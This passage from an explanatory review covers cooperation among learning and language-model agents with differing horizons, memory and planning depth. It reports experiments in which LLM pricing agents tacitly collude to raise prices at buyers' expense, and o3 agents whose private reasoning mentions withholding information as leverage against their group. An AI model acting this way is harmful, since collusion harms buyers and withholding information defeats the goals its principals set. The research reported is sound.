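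This can make cooperation unstable between agents with different horizons. Geng and colleagues gave all their agents the same δ, but their test uses each agent's own returns, so it can be run separately for two agents with different discount factors. Suppose one agent has δ = 0.6, the other has δ = 0.99, and both explore 10% of the time. The first is too impatient for win-stay, lose-shift, and the second is too patient for grim trigger. Each could learn to cooperate with a copy of itself, but neither rule is stable when they both use it. Lowering exploration to ε = 0.01 solves the problem, because both agents then pass the test for either rule.

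Geng and colleagues also found conditions for cases in which something other than a partner's memory carries the consequences of an action.

| What carries the consequences | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A reputation, which a new partner sees with probability *q* | Cooperate with agents in good standing | δ*q* > *c*/*b* |
| A shared environment, in which cooperating is worth *b*₁ when it is healthy and *b*₂ when it is degraded | Always cooperate | δ > *c*/(*b*₁−*b*₂) |
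| A shared environment used by groups of *k*, which multiplies contributions by *r*₁ when healthy and *r*₂ when degraded | Always cooperate | *k* < *r*₁ + δ(*r*₁−*r*₂), with δ(*r*₁−*r*₂) at least 1 |

The reputation condition applies to a simple case in which agents always defect on partners in bad standing and only have to learn how to treat the others. If partners see a reputation half the time, δ must exceed 2/3 in the standard game instead of 1/3. In the group condition, with the multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 used in the simulations, groups of three need δ of at least 0.625, groups of four need more than 0.75, and groups of five can't sustain cooperation however patient their agents are.

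These conditions determine whether agents that have learned to cooperate will keep doing so. They don't guarantee that agents will start cooperating, because always defecting is also stable. In the simulations of the repeated game, with *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.999, the agents started from defection and still moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Chance was part of the reason. Each update used a sample of 64 rounds, and an unrepresentative sample can shift an agent's estimates in favour of cooperation. In a separate one-shot game where both outcomes were stable, agents moved to cooperation faster when the samples were smaller. Unrepresentative samples can also move agents back to defection, though this happened less often in games where cooperating is the safer choice against an unpredictable partner.

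Agents may also cooperate in training without any incentive to. Geng and colleagues show that two identical Q-learners with optimistic starting estimates can mostly cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, where defecting always yields a higher reward. Whenever both switch to defection, their estimate for defecting drops quickly because they keep choosing it. Their old, high estimate for cooperating barely changes, so they soon switch back. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, this can happen as long as the exploration rate ε is below about 42%, but the cooperation disappears above that.

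### When valuing the future encourages defection

Leibo and colleagues found that agents with higher discount factors defected more readily in both gridworld games they studied. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire beams at each other. Two hits remove an agent from the game temporarily. Hitting earns no reward in itself, so the researchers counted frequent use of the beam as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are nearby. The researchers counted hunting alone as defection in this game.

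Leibo and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the effect of the discount factor in Gathering. Chasing the other agent away takes time that could be spent collecting apples, and the reward comes later, when the attacker has the apples to itself. If an attack loses the agent 3 apples now and brings one extra apple on each of ten steps, beginning five steps later, the extra apples are worth 1.46 apples now to an agent with δ = 0.8, which keeps collecting, and 3.85 to an agent with δ = 0.9, which attacks. When apples were very plentiful, even agents with high discount factors didn't learn to attack, since they couldn't have collected the extra apples. The researchers don't explain the effect of the discount factor in Wolfpack.

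Defection in Gathering thus brings a delayed reward, while defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma brings an immediate one. A longer horizon favours whichever action is rewarded later. It should discourage a purchasing agent from padding an order to get more parts this week, but it makes the agent more inclined to buy up the supplier's stock at a loss to drive the other firm out of business.

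Memory probably matters as well. In Geng and colleagues' study, agents could see their partner's last move and respond to it. In Leibo and colleagues' study, agents chose each action from their current view of the grid, which doesn't show who fired at whom a hundred steps ago. An agent that can't recognise a past attack can't punish it, so a patient agent has less reason to hold back.

The two studies also asked different questions. Geng and colleagues calculated which policies would last, whereas Leibo and colleagues observed which ones emerged from 40 million steps of training. Which policies emerge depends on how hard each one is to learn. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival takes skill, and less in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes skill. Neither study varied the timing of rewards,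 the agents' memory and the discount factor one at a time, so this explanation of why their results differ is an inference.

The two studies use "batch size" to mean different things, so a developer should also be careful with advice about it. Geng and colleagues mean the number of new rounds used for each update, and found that small batches help agents escape defection. Leibo and colleagues mean the size of the store of past experience an agent learns from, and found that agents with a larger store defected less.

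### Looking more steps ahead

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of planning depth without changing the discount factor. Its agents are built on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and scoring those outcomes against its preferences. In these experiments the score is mostly the expected payoff. A setting λ, from 0 to 1, gives the weight that an agent puts on its partner's payoff, and the rest of the weight goes to its own.

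The game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 5 points for a successful defection. At planning depth 1 the agent considers only the current round, and at depth 2 it also considers the next one. With λ = 0.3 and a partner playing tit-for-tat, the agent's cooperation rate rose from 0.470 at depth 1 to 0.947 at depth 2, and its average payoff rose from about 2.4 to about 2.9 points a round.

The payoffs explain the jump. Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate. If it cooperates too, both get 3, which it values at 3. If it defects, it gets 5 and its partner 0, which it values at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Cooperating gives it 0.5 less this round. But a tit-for-tat partner will copy the move, and having the partner cooperate next round is worth at least 1.5 to the agent. A one-step planner counts only the immediate loss, while a two-step planner also counts the later gain, much like the agent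 in the earlier example that kept postponing its defection.

Greater planning depth did not increase cooperation when the partner was another agent of the same design. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent of depth 1, 2 or 3 with a partner of depth 1 that had the same λ. The table shows the share of 100 rounds in which both agents cooperated, averaged over 20 runs.

| λ (both agents) | Depth 1 with depth 1 | Depth 2 with depth 1 | Depth 3 with depth 1 |
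|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| 0.4 | 0.529 | 0.478 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

At λ = 0.3 and 0.4, deeper planning reduced cooperation by five to seven percentage points. At other values of λ it made little difference, because the agents already cooperated almost never or almost always. The drop is modest and the table has no margins of error, but the direction fits the researchers' explanation. The one-step partner's next move hardly depended on what the deeper planner had just done, so the planner could see by looking ahead that it would gain nothing from restraint.

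Albarracin and colleagues call these results "self-play", but the second and third columns pair agents that plan to different depths. The table has no pair in which both agents look more than one step ahead, so it can't show whether a second deep planner would have responded better.

In a simpler version of the experiment, where each agent's model of its partner was fixed, cooperation at λ = 0.3 fell from 78% at depth 1 to 56% at depth 4. With a smaller gain from defecting, it rose from 17% to 20%. So depth has no fixed effect on cooperation. It makes an agent respond more strongly to whatever its model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that the partner won't reciprocate, a deeper planner will act on that mistake more consistently.

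The researchers also conclude that predicting a partner's behaviour does not produce cooperation unless the agent cares about the partner's payoff. Selfish agents that learned to predict each other never both cooperated, while agents with λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. But all these agents planned only one step ahead, and a selfish agent that considers a single round should defect whatever it expects its partner to do. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether selfish agents would cooperate if they predicted accurately and planned further ahead.

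Caring about the partner can make up for a short planning horizon, but it also lets a selfish partner exploit the agent. An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that defected throughout, and earned about 5 points less per round. In a similar test against a partner programmed always to defect, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated, because nothing in its design let it stop caring about its partner.

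Anyone who repeats such a test should check whether the planner divides each plan's total score by the number of steps. Albarracin and colleagues point out that this division makes the agent's choices more random as depth increases, so a change in cooperation could come from the randomness rather than the foresight. They avoided the problem by leaving the totals undivided.

### Training agents for partners with other horizons

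A developer should first make sure that agents can learn restraint. Each training episode must be long enough to include both the restraint and its reward, or value estimates must carry over between episodes. The agent must also see what its partner did earlier. If either condition is unmet, choosing better training partners will help little.

A developer can train an agent against many different partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using sequence models, the family of neural networks that includes language models. A sequence model can adapt to what has happened so far in an episode without changing its weights. After training against diverse partners, the agents had learned to work out a good response to each partner during the episode. Weis and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning,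 with each agent trained separately and enough variety among partners, is a scalable way to learn cooperation.

This approach may also ease the problem of late rewards. If the partner adapts within the episode, an honest order in week 2 can change what the partner does in week 5, so the agent can be rewarded for restraint while it is still collecting experience with that partner.

Training with diverse partners assumes that the partners in deployment resemble those in training, so the training partners have to differ in the ways that matter. For hidden horizons, their discount factors should range from very low to very high. Some should have private deadlines and cooperate until their last round, like the purchasing agent that padded only its thirteenth order. Even then, two adaptive agents that begin by distrusting each other could settle on constant defection. The trained agent could also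 be unprepared for an unfamiliar vendor's agent or for a relationship much longer than any training episode.

Another approach is to train an agent to account for how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. If padding its orders teaches its partner to pad too, an agent that foresees this has a reason to order honestly. Earlier methods modelled only a few of the partner's learning updates. FURTHER, a method from 2022, instead models the behaviour that partners eventually settle into and aims to maximise long-run average reward. Weis and colleagues object that existing methods often either rely on possibly inconsistent assumptions about how partners learn or strictly divide agents into fast, naive learners and slower ones that observe them.

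In deployment, the partner may not be learning. If its vendor has frozen its weights and it keeps no memory between sessions, an agent that gives up points to teach it better habits wastes those points. The long-run average is also a poor target for an agent with a deadline, because it puts no extra weight on the rounds before the deadline.

A developer who controls a whole team of agents can train them together over many discount factors. Each agent receives a new δ as an input at the start of each episode, learns one policy that covers the whole range, and gains experience with partners whose δ it can't see. The operator can then set the horizon at deployment without retraining, as long as it falls within the training range. This works best if the agents mostly deal with each other, because an outside agent with the same δ may have learned quite different conventions.

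The policy is also likely to be least reliable at the longest planning horizons, because estimates take hundreds of times longer to settle at δ = 0.999 than at δ = 0.5. A developer who gives every discount factor the same amount of training could end up with patient agents that defect only because they haven't finished learning. And where defecting means giving up some reward now for more later, as in Gathering, agents trained at the longest horizons may correctly learn to be the most aggressive.

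Agents can also learn to choose among whole strategies instead of single moves. In a further simulation by Geng and colleagues, each agent picked from 100 rules for responding to its partner's last move, and its reward was that rule's long-run average payoff. This largely removes the credit assignment problem, since an agent no longer has to connect one honest order with a reward many rounds later. The population first moved towards constant defection, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that cooperates after about a quarter of defections. The favoured rule then kept changing in a cycle, but cooperation stayed close to 100%.

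The developer has to calculate or simulate how each rule performs over a long period against the current population, which is hard to do with outside partners. The long-run average also gives every agent an unlimited horizon, whatever its operator wants. An agent trained this way for a firm with a quarterly target might keep cooperating well after the firm would prefer it to stop. If the firm then retrains it on the quarterly figures, its partners will face an agent with a much shorter horizon and won't be able to see that it has changed.

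## What language-model agents do when their horizons differ

Keppo and colleagues compared the prices that mixed-horizon pairs of language-model sellers set with those of pairs whose horizons were equal.

### The pricing experiment

Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. In each round, both choose a price at the same time, and each buyer then picks one of the products or buys nothing. If each seller cares only about its own profit in that round, both charge about $1.47, the competitive price. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about $1.92.

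Each seller ran on a copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Its prompt contained an instruction to maximise discounted profit, a discount factor, its unit cost and the plan it had written in the previous round. The prompt also included up to 100 rounds of the seller's own prices, sales and profits, and its rival's prices. It left out the demand formula and the rival's discount factor.

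A game ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Competing sellers' prices can converge as easily as colluding sellers' prices, so only the price level shows whether they cooperated.

The researchers first checked that the model could set sensible prices. When they gave it the demand formula for a single round, it set a price within 5% of the competitive price in 88 of 100 decisions. When they hid the formula from a lone seller, it tried prices of up to $5 and had settled by round 224 at $1.82, within 1% of the best price. They then used pairs with equal horizons to check the discount factor itself.

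Keppo and colleagues ran ten games for each kind of pair, and later repeated the main conditions on GPT-5-mini, a closed OpenAI model, with five games each. Newer models have since superseded both. "Patient" below means δ = 0.95 and "short-sighted" means δ = 0. The last column gives each seller's profit per potential buyer, calculated from the average price using the experiment's demand formula. For comparison, a seller earns $0.22 at the competitive price and $0.34 at the best joint price.

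| Model | Pair | Average price | Compared with $1.47 | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Both short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% | $0.22 |
| DeepSeek | One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | +10% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek | Both patient, one can't see its rival's prices | $1.58 | +7% | $0.26 |
| DeepSeek | Both patient | $1.80 | +22% | $0.33 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both short-sighted | $1.05 | −29% | $0.02 |
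| GPT-5-mini | One patient, one short-sighted | $2.00 | +36% | $0.33 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both patient, one can't see its rival's prices | $2.09 | +42% | $0.32 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both patient | $2.31 | +57% | $0.24 |

With both models, a short-sighted partner lowered the price but didn't always lower profits. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers priced so far above the level that maximizes joint profit that they earned little more than competitors would, while the mixed pair came close to the maximum profit. Price is therefore a poor measure of how well two sellers cooperate, although it does measure the harm to buyers.

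A seller that maximises only the current round's profit should answer a rival's price of $1.05 with about $1.33, but the short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers kept their prices near cost. The model evidently didn't interpret δ = 0 as "maximise this round's profit", so an operator can't assume that the same δ will produce the same behaviour in a different model.

### Why the mixed pair still priced above the competitive level

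According to Keppo and colleagues, the drop from 22% to 10% occurs because a short-sighted seller, which gains nothing from later rounds, has no reason to hold a high price and can't credibly threaten to punish a rival. The patient seller then has less reason to hold out for $1.80. In the game they describe in detail, prices settled by about round 25, with the patient seller at $1.65 and the short-sighted one at $1.60. In its written reasoning, the patient seller mentioned avoiding a price war, while the short-sighted seller mentioned pricing slightly below its rival. The researchers treat this reasoning as only suggestive because they can't confirm that it reflects how the model reached its price.

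That explains the fall, but not why prices stayed 10% above the competitive level. Under the demand formula, a seller that cares only about the current round does best at $1.55 when its rival charges $1.65. A patient seller that expects this kind of reply earns the most at about $1.65, which is what the patient seller charged. The match could be luck, because it comes from one game and nearby prices earn almost as much. But prices of $1.65 and $1.55 would average almost 9% above the competitive level, so nearly all of the 10% could come from a patient seller leading and a short-sighted one following, without any cooperation. The short-sighted seller charged five cents more than its best price, which cost it only about 1% of its profit.

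The results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that a difference in horizons itself disrupts coordination. The mixed pair's average price of $1.62 is close to $1.64, the midpoint between the average prices of the two kinds of pair with equal horizons. That is roughly what would happen if each short-sighted seller lowered the price by a fixed amount, regardless of its partner. With GPT-5-mini, the mixed pair's price was well above the midpoint.

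A discount factor of 0 is also an extreme case. Given the profits in this market, two sellers using grim trigger can sustain a price of $1.80 if both have δ of at least about 0.26. Sellers with δ = 0.95 and δ = 0.5 have very different horizons, but both exceed this threshold. Two firms that reprice every day, one with quarterly targets and the other with five-year targets, would exceed it even more easily. The experiment shows what happens when one seller places no value on future profits, so it provides little evidence about such firms.

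### What the experiment leaves open about hidden horizons

No seller's prompt included its rival's discount factor in any condition, so the experiment varies the horizons but does not test whether hiding them matters. Running every pair twice, once with the rival's discount factor in the prompt and once without, could separate the two effects.

Hiding the horizons didn't prevent cooperation here, since two patient DeepSeek sellers reached $1.80 without knowing each other's δ. The belief threshold helps explain why. A seller that charges $1.80 while its rival charges $1.47 earns about $0.07 less than it would by competing, but only for one round. If the rival cooperates, the seller gains about $0.10 in every round. At δ = 0.95, it should take that risk if it thinks there is at least a 3% chance that the rival will cooperate. Hidden horizons would be a bigger obstacle in a market where one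 bad round could bankrupt a seller.

Keppo and colleagues did test the effect of hiding past prices. Both sellers in that condition had δ = 0.95, but only one could see what the other had charged. In their model, what matters to a seller is the probability ρ that its *partner* will detect a defection. With T, R and P again standing for the payoffs from successful defection, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the feasibility condition becomes

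δ ≥ (T−R) / [(T−R) + ρ(R−P)].

In the standard game, an agent needs δ of at least 1/(1+2ρ), where ρ is the probability that its partner detects a padded order. This minimum is 1/3 if the partner always detects padded orders, 1/2 if it detects half of them, and 5/6 if it detects one in ten.

The sellers' behaviour fits the model. In the game described in detail, the seller without price data held its price at $1.60. The other seller tested higher prices, saw no response, and eventually settled at $1.55. An assessor who saw only that undercutting might conclude that the seller was short-sighted, although it had a long horizon and its rival couldn't see its prices.

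Agents with equal horizons and full price data sometimes failed to coordinate too. When a patient DeepSeek seller faced a Q-learning agent that also had δ = 0.95, their prices never settled within 1,000 rounds and ended 2 to 8% above the competitive level. The Q-learning agent had learned its policy against another Q-learner and didn't respond to the language model's attempts to hold prices steady. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version disrupted coordination much less. The price still rose by 21%, but it took an average of 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

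### When the people outside the pair pay for cooperation

The sellers collude tacitly, keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. When both prices rise from $1.47 to $1.80, buyers lose about $1.40 for every extra dollar the sellers earn, by the usual measure of consumer surplus for this kind of demand. By contrast, when two purchasing agents stop padding their orders, they save their firms the cost of useless deposits and give their supplier a more accurate picture of demand.

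Before trying to make two agents cooperate, a designer should therefore decide whether cooperation is desirable by asking whom it would harm outside the pair. Almost any measure that promotes cooperation can be useful or harmful depending on the answer. Sharing order histories can help two purchasing agents trust each other, while sharing price histories helps two competing sellers collude. A marketplace that hosts both buyers' and sellers' agents therefore can't sensibly apply one disclosure rule to all of them. Keppo and colleagues connect their result on price data to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which targeted the use of competitors' non-public data in pricing software. They also suggest that authorities reviewing a merger consider whether it would give pricing agents the same objectives, not only the same algorithms.

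Having more sellers reduced collusion, though less than the published percentages suggest. Three patient DeepSeek sellers charged $2.00, four charged $1.63 and five ended at about $1.51. The paper reports the five-seller price as 3% above the competitive price, but it uses the two-seller competitive price of $1.47 for any number of sellers. With five sellers, the same demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31, so the five were still charging about 15% more than that.

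An explicit instruction not to collude had a much larger effect. It cut the price charged by two patient GPT-5-mini sellers from $2.31 to $1.04, which is below the competitive level and leaves almost no profit. Few firms would voluntarily give their agents this instruction, and the researchers consider it impractical at present to verify what a firm's prompt contains.

### The same stated horizon can produce different behaviour

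Two agents can also act as if their horizons differ even when their prompts give them the same horizon. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other and against ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat. A player that defected while its opponent cooperated scored 5 points. After each of the five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them.

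Every prompt stated a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the match would end after each round, corresponding to δ = 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 1/2, so lasting cooperation was feasible in the first two conditions but not the third. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance of ending | 75% chance of ending |
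|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

At 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as the theory prescribes, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini grew from 2 agents to 16 out of 24. Each condition ran only once, and GPT-4o mini made just 194 decisions in that tournament, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

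The models had to explain each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. The Gemini models referred to the match's likely length more often than the OpenAI models did. The size of the difference is unclear, because the overall tally gives 95% against 76%, while the breakdown by tournament works out at about 70% against 58%. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini referred to the length in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10.

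Models that referred to the horizon didn't always use it well. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end, then cooperated to build trust. In the same tournament, Gemini miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated on that basis. The researchers take errors like this as evidence that the written reasoning shapes the move. That seems plausible for this case, but the rest of their evidence is correlational.

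A seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, from Anthropic, at a 10% chance of ending. All three language models cooperated in at least 92% of rounds. They differed most after a partner exploited them, when Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%. A single padded order would therefore have had very different consequences depending on which vendor's agent was on the other side, even though all three were given the same horizon.

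Newer models have superseded all five models in these tournaments, so the ranking may no longer hold. Affonso's comparison of successive versions found that OpenAI's smaller models became less cooperative and Google's Flash models more cooperative. Whatever the current ranking, an operator should measure how an agent's behaviour changes with the stated horizon, because a model that cooperates at every horizon looks perfectly patient unless it is tested at a short one.

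### Reminding an agent to look ahead

Some agents act as though only the current round counts, even when told to maximize their total score. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found this in the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, over 30-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model would assume that its partner cooperates with some fixed probability *p*, compare an expected payoff of 3*p* from cooperating with 4*p* + 1 from defecting, and defect. That calculation is correct for one round, but it leaves out any effect of the choice on what the partner does later.

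The researchers added one sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. They tested it on Qwen3-8B and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model without the extended reasoning step. Both models have since been superseded. Each played against four fixed strategies, two generous and two extortionate. A generous partner always continues mutual cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. An extortionate partner never cooperates after the agent defects, and sometimes defects even after the agent cooperates.

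With the reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated more, and more steadily, with generous partners. Its cooperation with extortionate partners collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. The gap between its cooperation rates with the two kinds of partner grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. Llama hardly changed, cooperating slightly more with extortionate partners than with generous ones whether or not it had the reminder.

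A wide gap, which Jung and colleagues count as a sign of healthy reciprocity, does not produce the highest score. Their published probabilities imply that, against the harsher extortionate strategy, an agent that always cooperates averages about 1.9 points a round, and one that always defects averages about 1. Against the milder one, the averages are about 2.5 and 1. Always cooperating also scores higher than always defecting against both generous strategies. An agent that maximised its total would therefore have kept cooperating despite the extortion, at least until the last round.

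The reminder made Qwen3-8B better at judging whom to reward, but not better at maximising its long-term score. Whether an operator should want that depends on the partner. Refusing an extortionate partner makes sense if the partner can learn from the refusal, as another vendor's agent might. These four strategies couldn't learn, so refusing only lost Qwen3-8B points.

Some models cooperate more when they have patient partners, while others take advantage of them and cooperate less. Jung and colleagues also formed groups of five agents in which two had instructions to keep cooperating through occasional defections. Compared with groups without such partners, the other three agents cooperated 14 percentage points more when they ran on Qwen3-8B and about 12 points less when they ran on Llama.

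### When a longer record makes agents less forgiving

An agent needs a record of past moves to infer its partner's horizon. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer record often hurt rather than helped. In its experiments, copies of the same model played four games for up to 500 rounds, and the number of past rounds each agent could see varied from none to 80. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and asked for long-term reward, so both sides knew the horizon was long.

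Most agents mostly defected when they saw no history. Cooperation usually peaked when they saw between one and five past rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, it then fell as they saw more rounds, while in the other 10 it stayed at 95% or more.

The Prisoner's Dilemma was the least affected game. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-4-Scout-17B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated almost without exception at every length from one round to 80. Mistral-7B slipped from 100% to 85%. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99% with one round of history to 36% with five and 21% with 80. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, even GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 75% with two rounds to 4% with 80. (Newer models have superseded at least the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models.)

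Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation to what the record contains rather than its length. An occasional defection provokes retaliation, and when the prompt holds 80 rounds, both stay in it long afterwards. The researchers tested this in a game of trust by keeping 80 rounds in the prompt but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried, which rules out length alone as the cause. The result doesn't show that the agents reason badly, because a sensible agent would also trust a partner with such a good record.

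Agents with different memory lengths can form an unequal pair, much as agents with different horizons do. When an agent that saw two rounds was paired with one that saw 80, they cooperated less than two short-memory agents would have, and the long-memory agent was usually responsible. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the long-memory agent cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner, which kept trusting it and losing as a result.

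Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the game where it reduced Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation most, the model, given 80 rounds of history, cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it answered directly. The content of the reasoning also seemed to matter, since models that kept cooperating wrote more about long-term gains, even though some of them also mentioned past defections in up to about 90% of their explanations.

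The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking explanations from the common-fund game to test whether this kind of reasoning protects cooperation. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. But 98% of the training explanations ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned partly to cooperate whatever happens. Anyone who copies the method could check for this by testing the model against a partner that always defects.

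The main danger in belief updating is that an agent counts the same evidence many times. In the earlier example of Bayesian updating, a single defection cut the probability that the partner had a long horizon from 40% to 4%. Suppose the agent then retaliates, and both defect for the next 29 rounds. Mutual defection reveals nothing about the partner's horizon, so the probability should stay at 4%. If the partner then cooperates three times in a row, the probability should rise to 82%, using the same rates as before.

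An agent that treats all 30 defections as separate evidence reaches a very different belief, and would need about 52 cooperative moves in a row to get back to 4%. It is not known whether language models make exactly this error, but it would produce the pattern that Liu and colleagues found, in which one old quarrel outweighs all later interactions.

Cutting the record to a few rounds avoids the problem, but an agent that remembers only two rounds can't notice that its partner pads an order every tenth week. A better record would mark whether each of the partner's defections was unprovoked or a response to the agent's own, so that a long series of retaliations counts only once.

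## Testing a system and finding the cause of a failure

When two agents defect on each other, a tester shouldn't assume that hidden horizons are the cause. Many agents in *The Memory Curse* stopped cooperating even though their long horizon wasn't hidden from them. Language-model agents also often fail to work together when nothing in their horizons or incentives discourages it.

### Failures without a motive

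*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) put ten copies of a model in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. Each agent held different pieces of information and had tasks that needed four pieces. Agents kept any piece they sent, and were all instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Even an agent that planned only for the current round had no reason to refuse a request. Over 20 rounds, a simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks, while OpenAI's o3 completed 34.

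A low score could mean that the agents wouldn't share or that they didn't know what to ask for. To separate these two causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives each score as a share of the simple program's score, averaged over five runs.

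| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

When its requests were answered automatically, o3 nearly matched the program, so it could ask and submit effectively. It failed because it didn't share information. About 39% of its recorded private thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but asked badly.

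The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in normal play, yet its score fell by two thirds when the system sent the requests automatically. Unwillingness probably doesn't explain the drop, because an unwilling agent would have refused requests in normal play too. The system sent requests every round to the agents listed as holding a missing piece, and the volume may have reduced the model's performance. Anyone who uses this method should check that the automated half of the exchange resembles what agents normally face.

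The researchers conclude that unwilling models need incentives and incompetent ones need explicit procedures. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output. But GPT-5-mini, which the test had classed as unwilling, gained more from a three-step procedure (99%) than from the bonus (75%), and Gemini-2.5-Flash gained only 21% from the procedure. A tester can use the diagnosis to choose which remedy to try first, but still has to check whether it works.

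### Where joint plans break down

*When Plans Collide* (2026) divides joint planning into three stages, in which agents learn what they need to know about each other, commit to a shared plan, and then act on it. Pairs of language-model agents had trouble at every stage. They told each other too little, settled on early proposals before either had the information to judge them, and abandoned agreed plans when it was time to act.

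*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports results from a very similar game. Two agents send each other up to five messages each, then draw on a shared stock of resources for their private projects. If their combined requests exceed the stock, both get nothing that round. The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information. Yet even when the agents' goals were fully compatible, pairs reached the best joint plan in only 70% of rounds.

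The researchers then showed both agents' projects to pairs made up of GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. These pairs earned 85% of the possible total, up from 80%, but reached the best plan no more often (50% of rounds, compared with 53%). They abandoned agreements about as often as before. After a poor but workable result, they repeated the same split 47% of the time, up from 23%. Disclosure corrected most of their mistakes about each other, but much of the failure remained. The same could happen if agents disclosed their horizons. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found something similar in negotiations, where sellers with information about the buyer formed fairly accurate beliefs but didn't benefit from them.

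In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible but often affect the same code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
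|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner weren't carrying it out |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise its partner couldn't check |
| Communication | 26% | An agent left a question unanswered or didn't pass on key information |

With only 50 cases, the true share of expectation failures could be from about 29% to 56%, so the ranking is uncertain. Commitment failures matter most to a tester because they look like defection in a log. If a purchasing agent announces an honest order and then pads it, it may have planned to pad the order all along, or it may have lost track of what it said.

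*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that other tests could use. Each of 32 models solved mazes with a full map, then alone with two half-maps, and then as two copies with one half-map each. The second version measures how hard it is to combine the information, so any further drop in the third comes from having to work together. Nearly every model did worse in the third version. In one exchange, a copy of Grok-3 gave positions as row and column, and the other copy read them as column and row.

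The order of speaking also affected the score. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 out of 1 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did.

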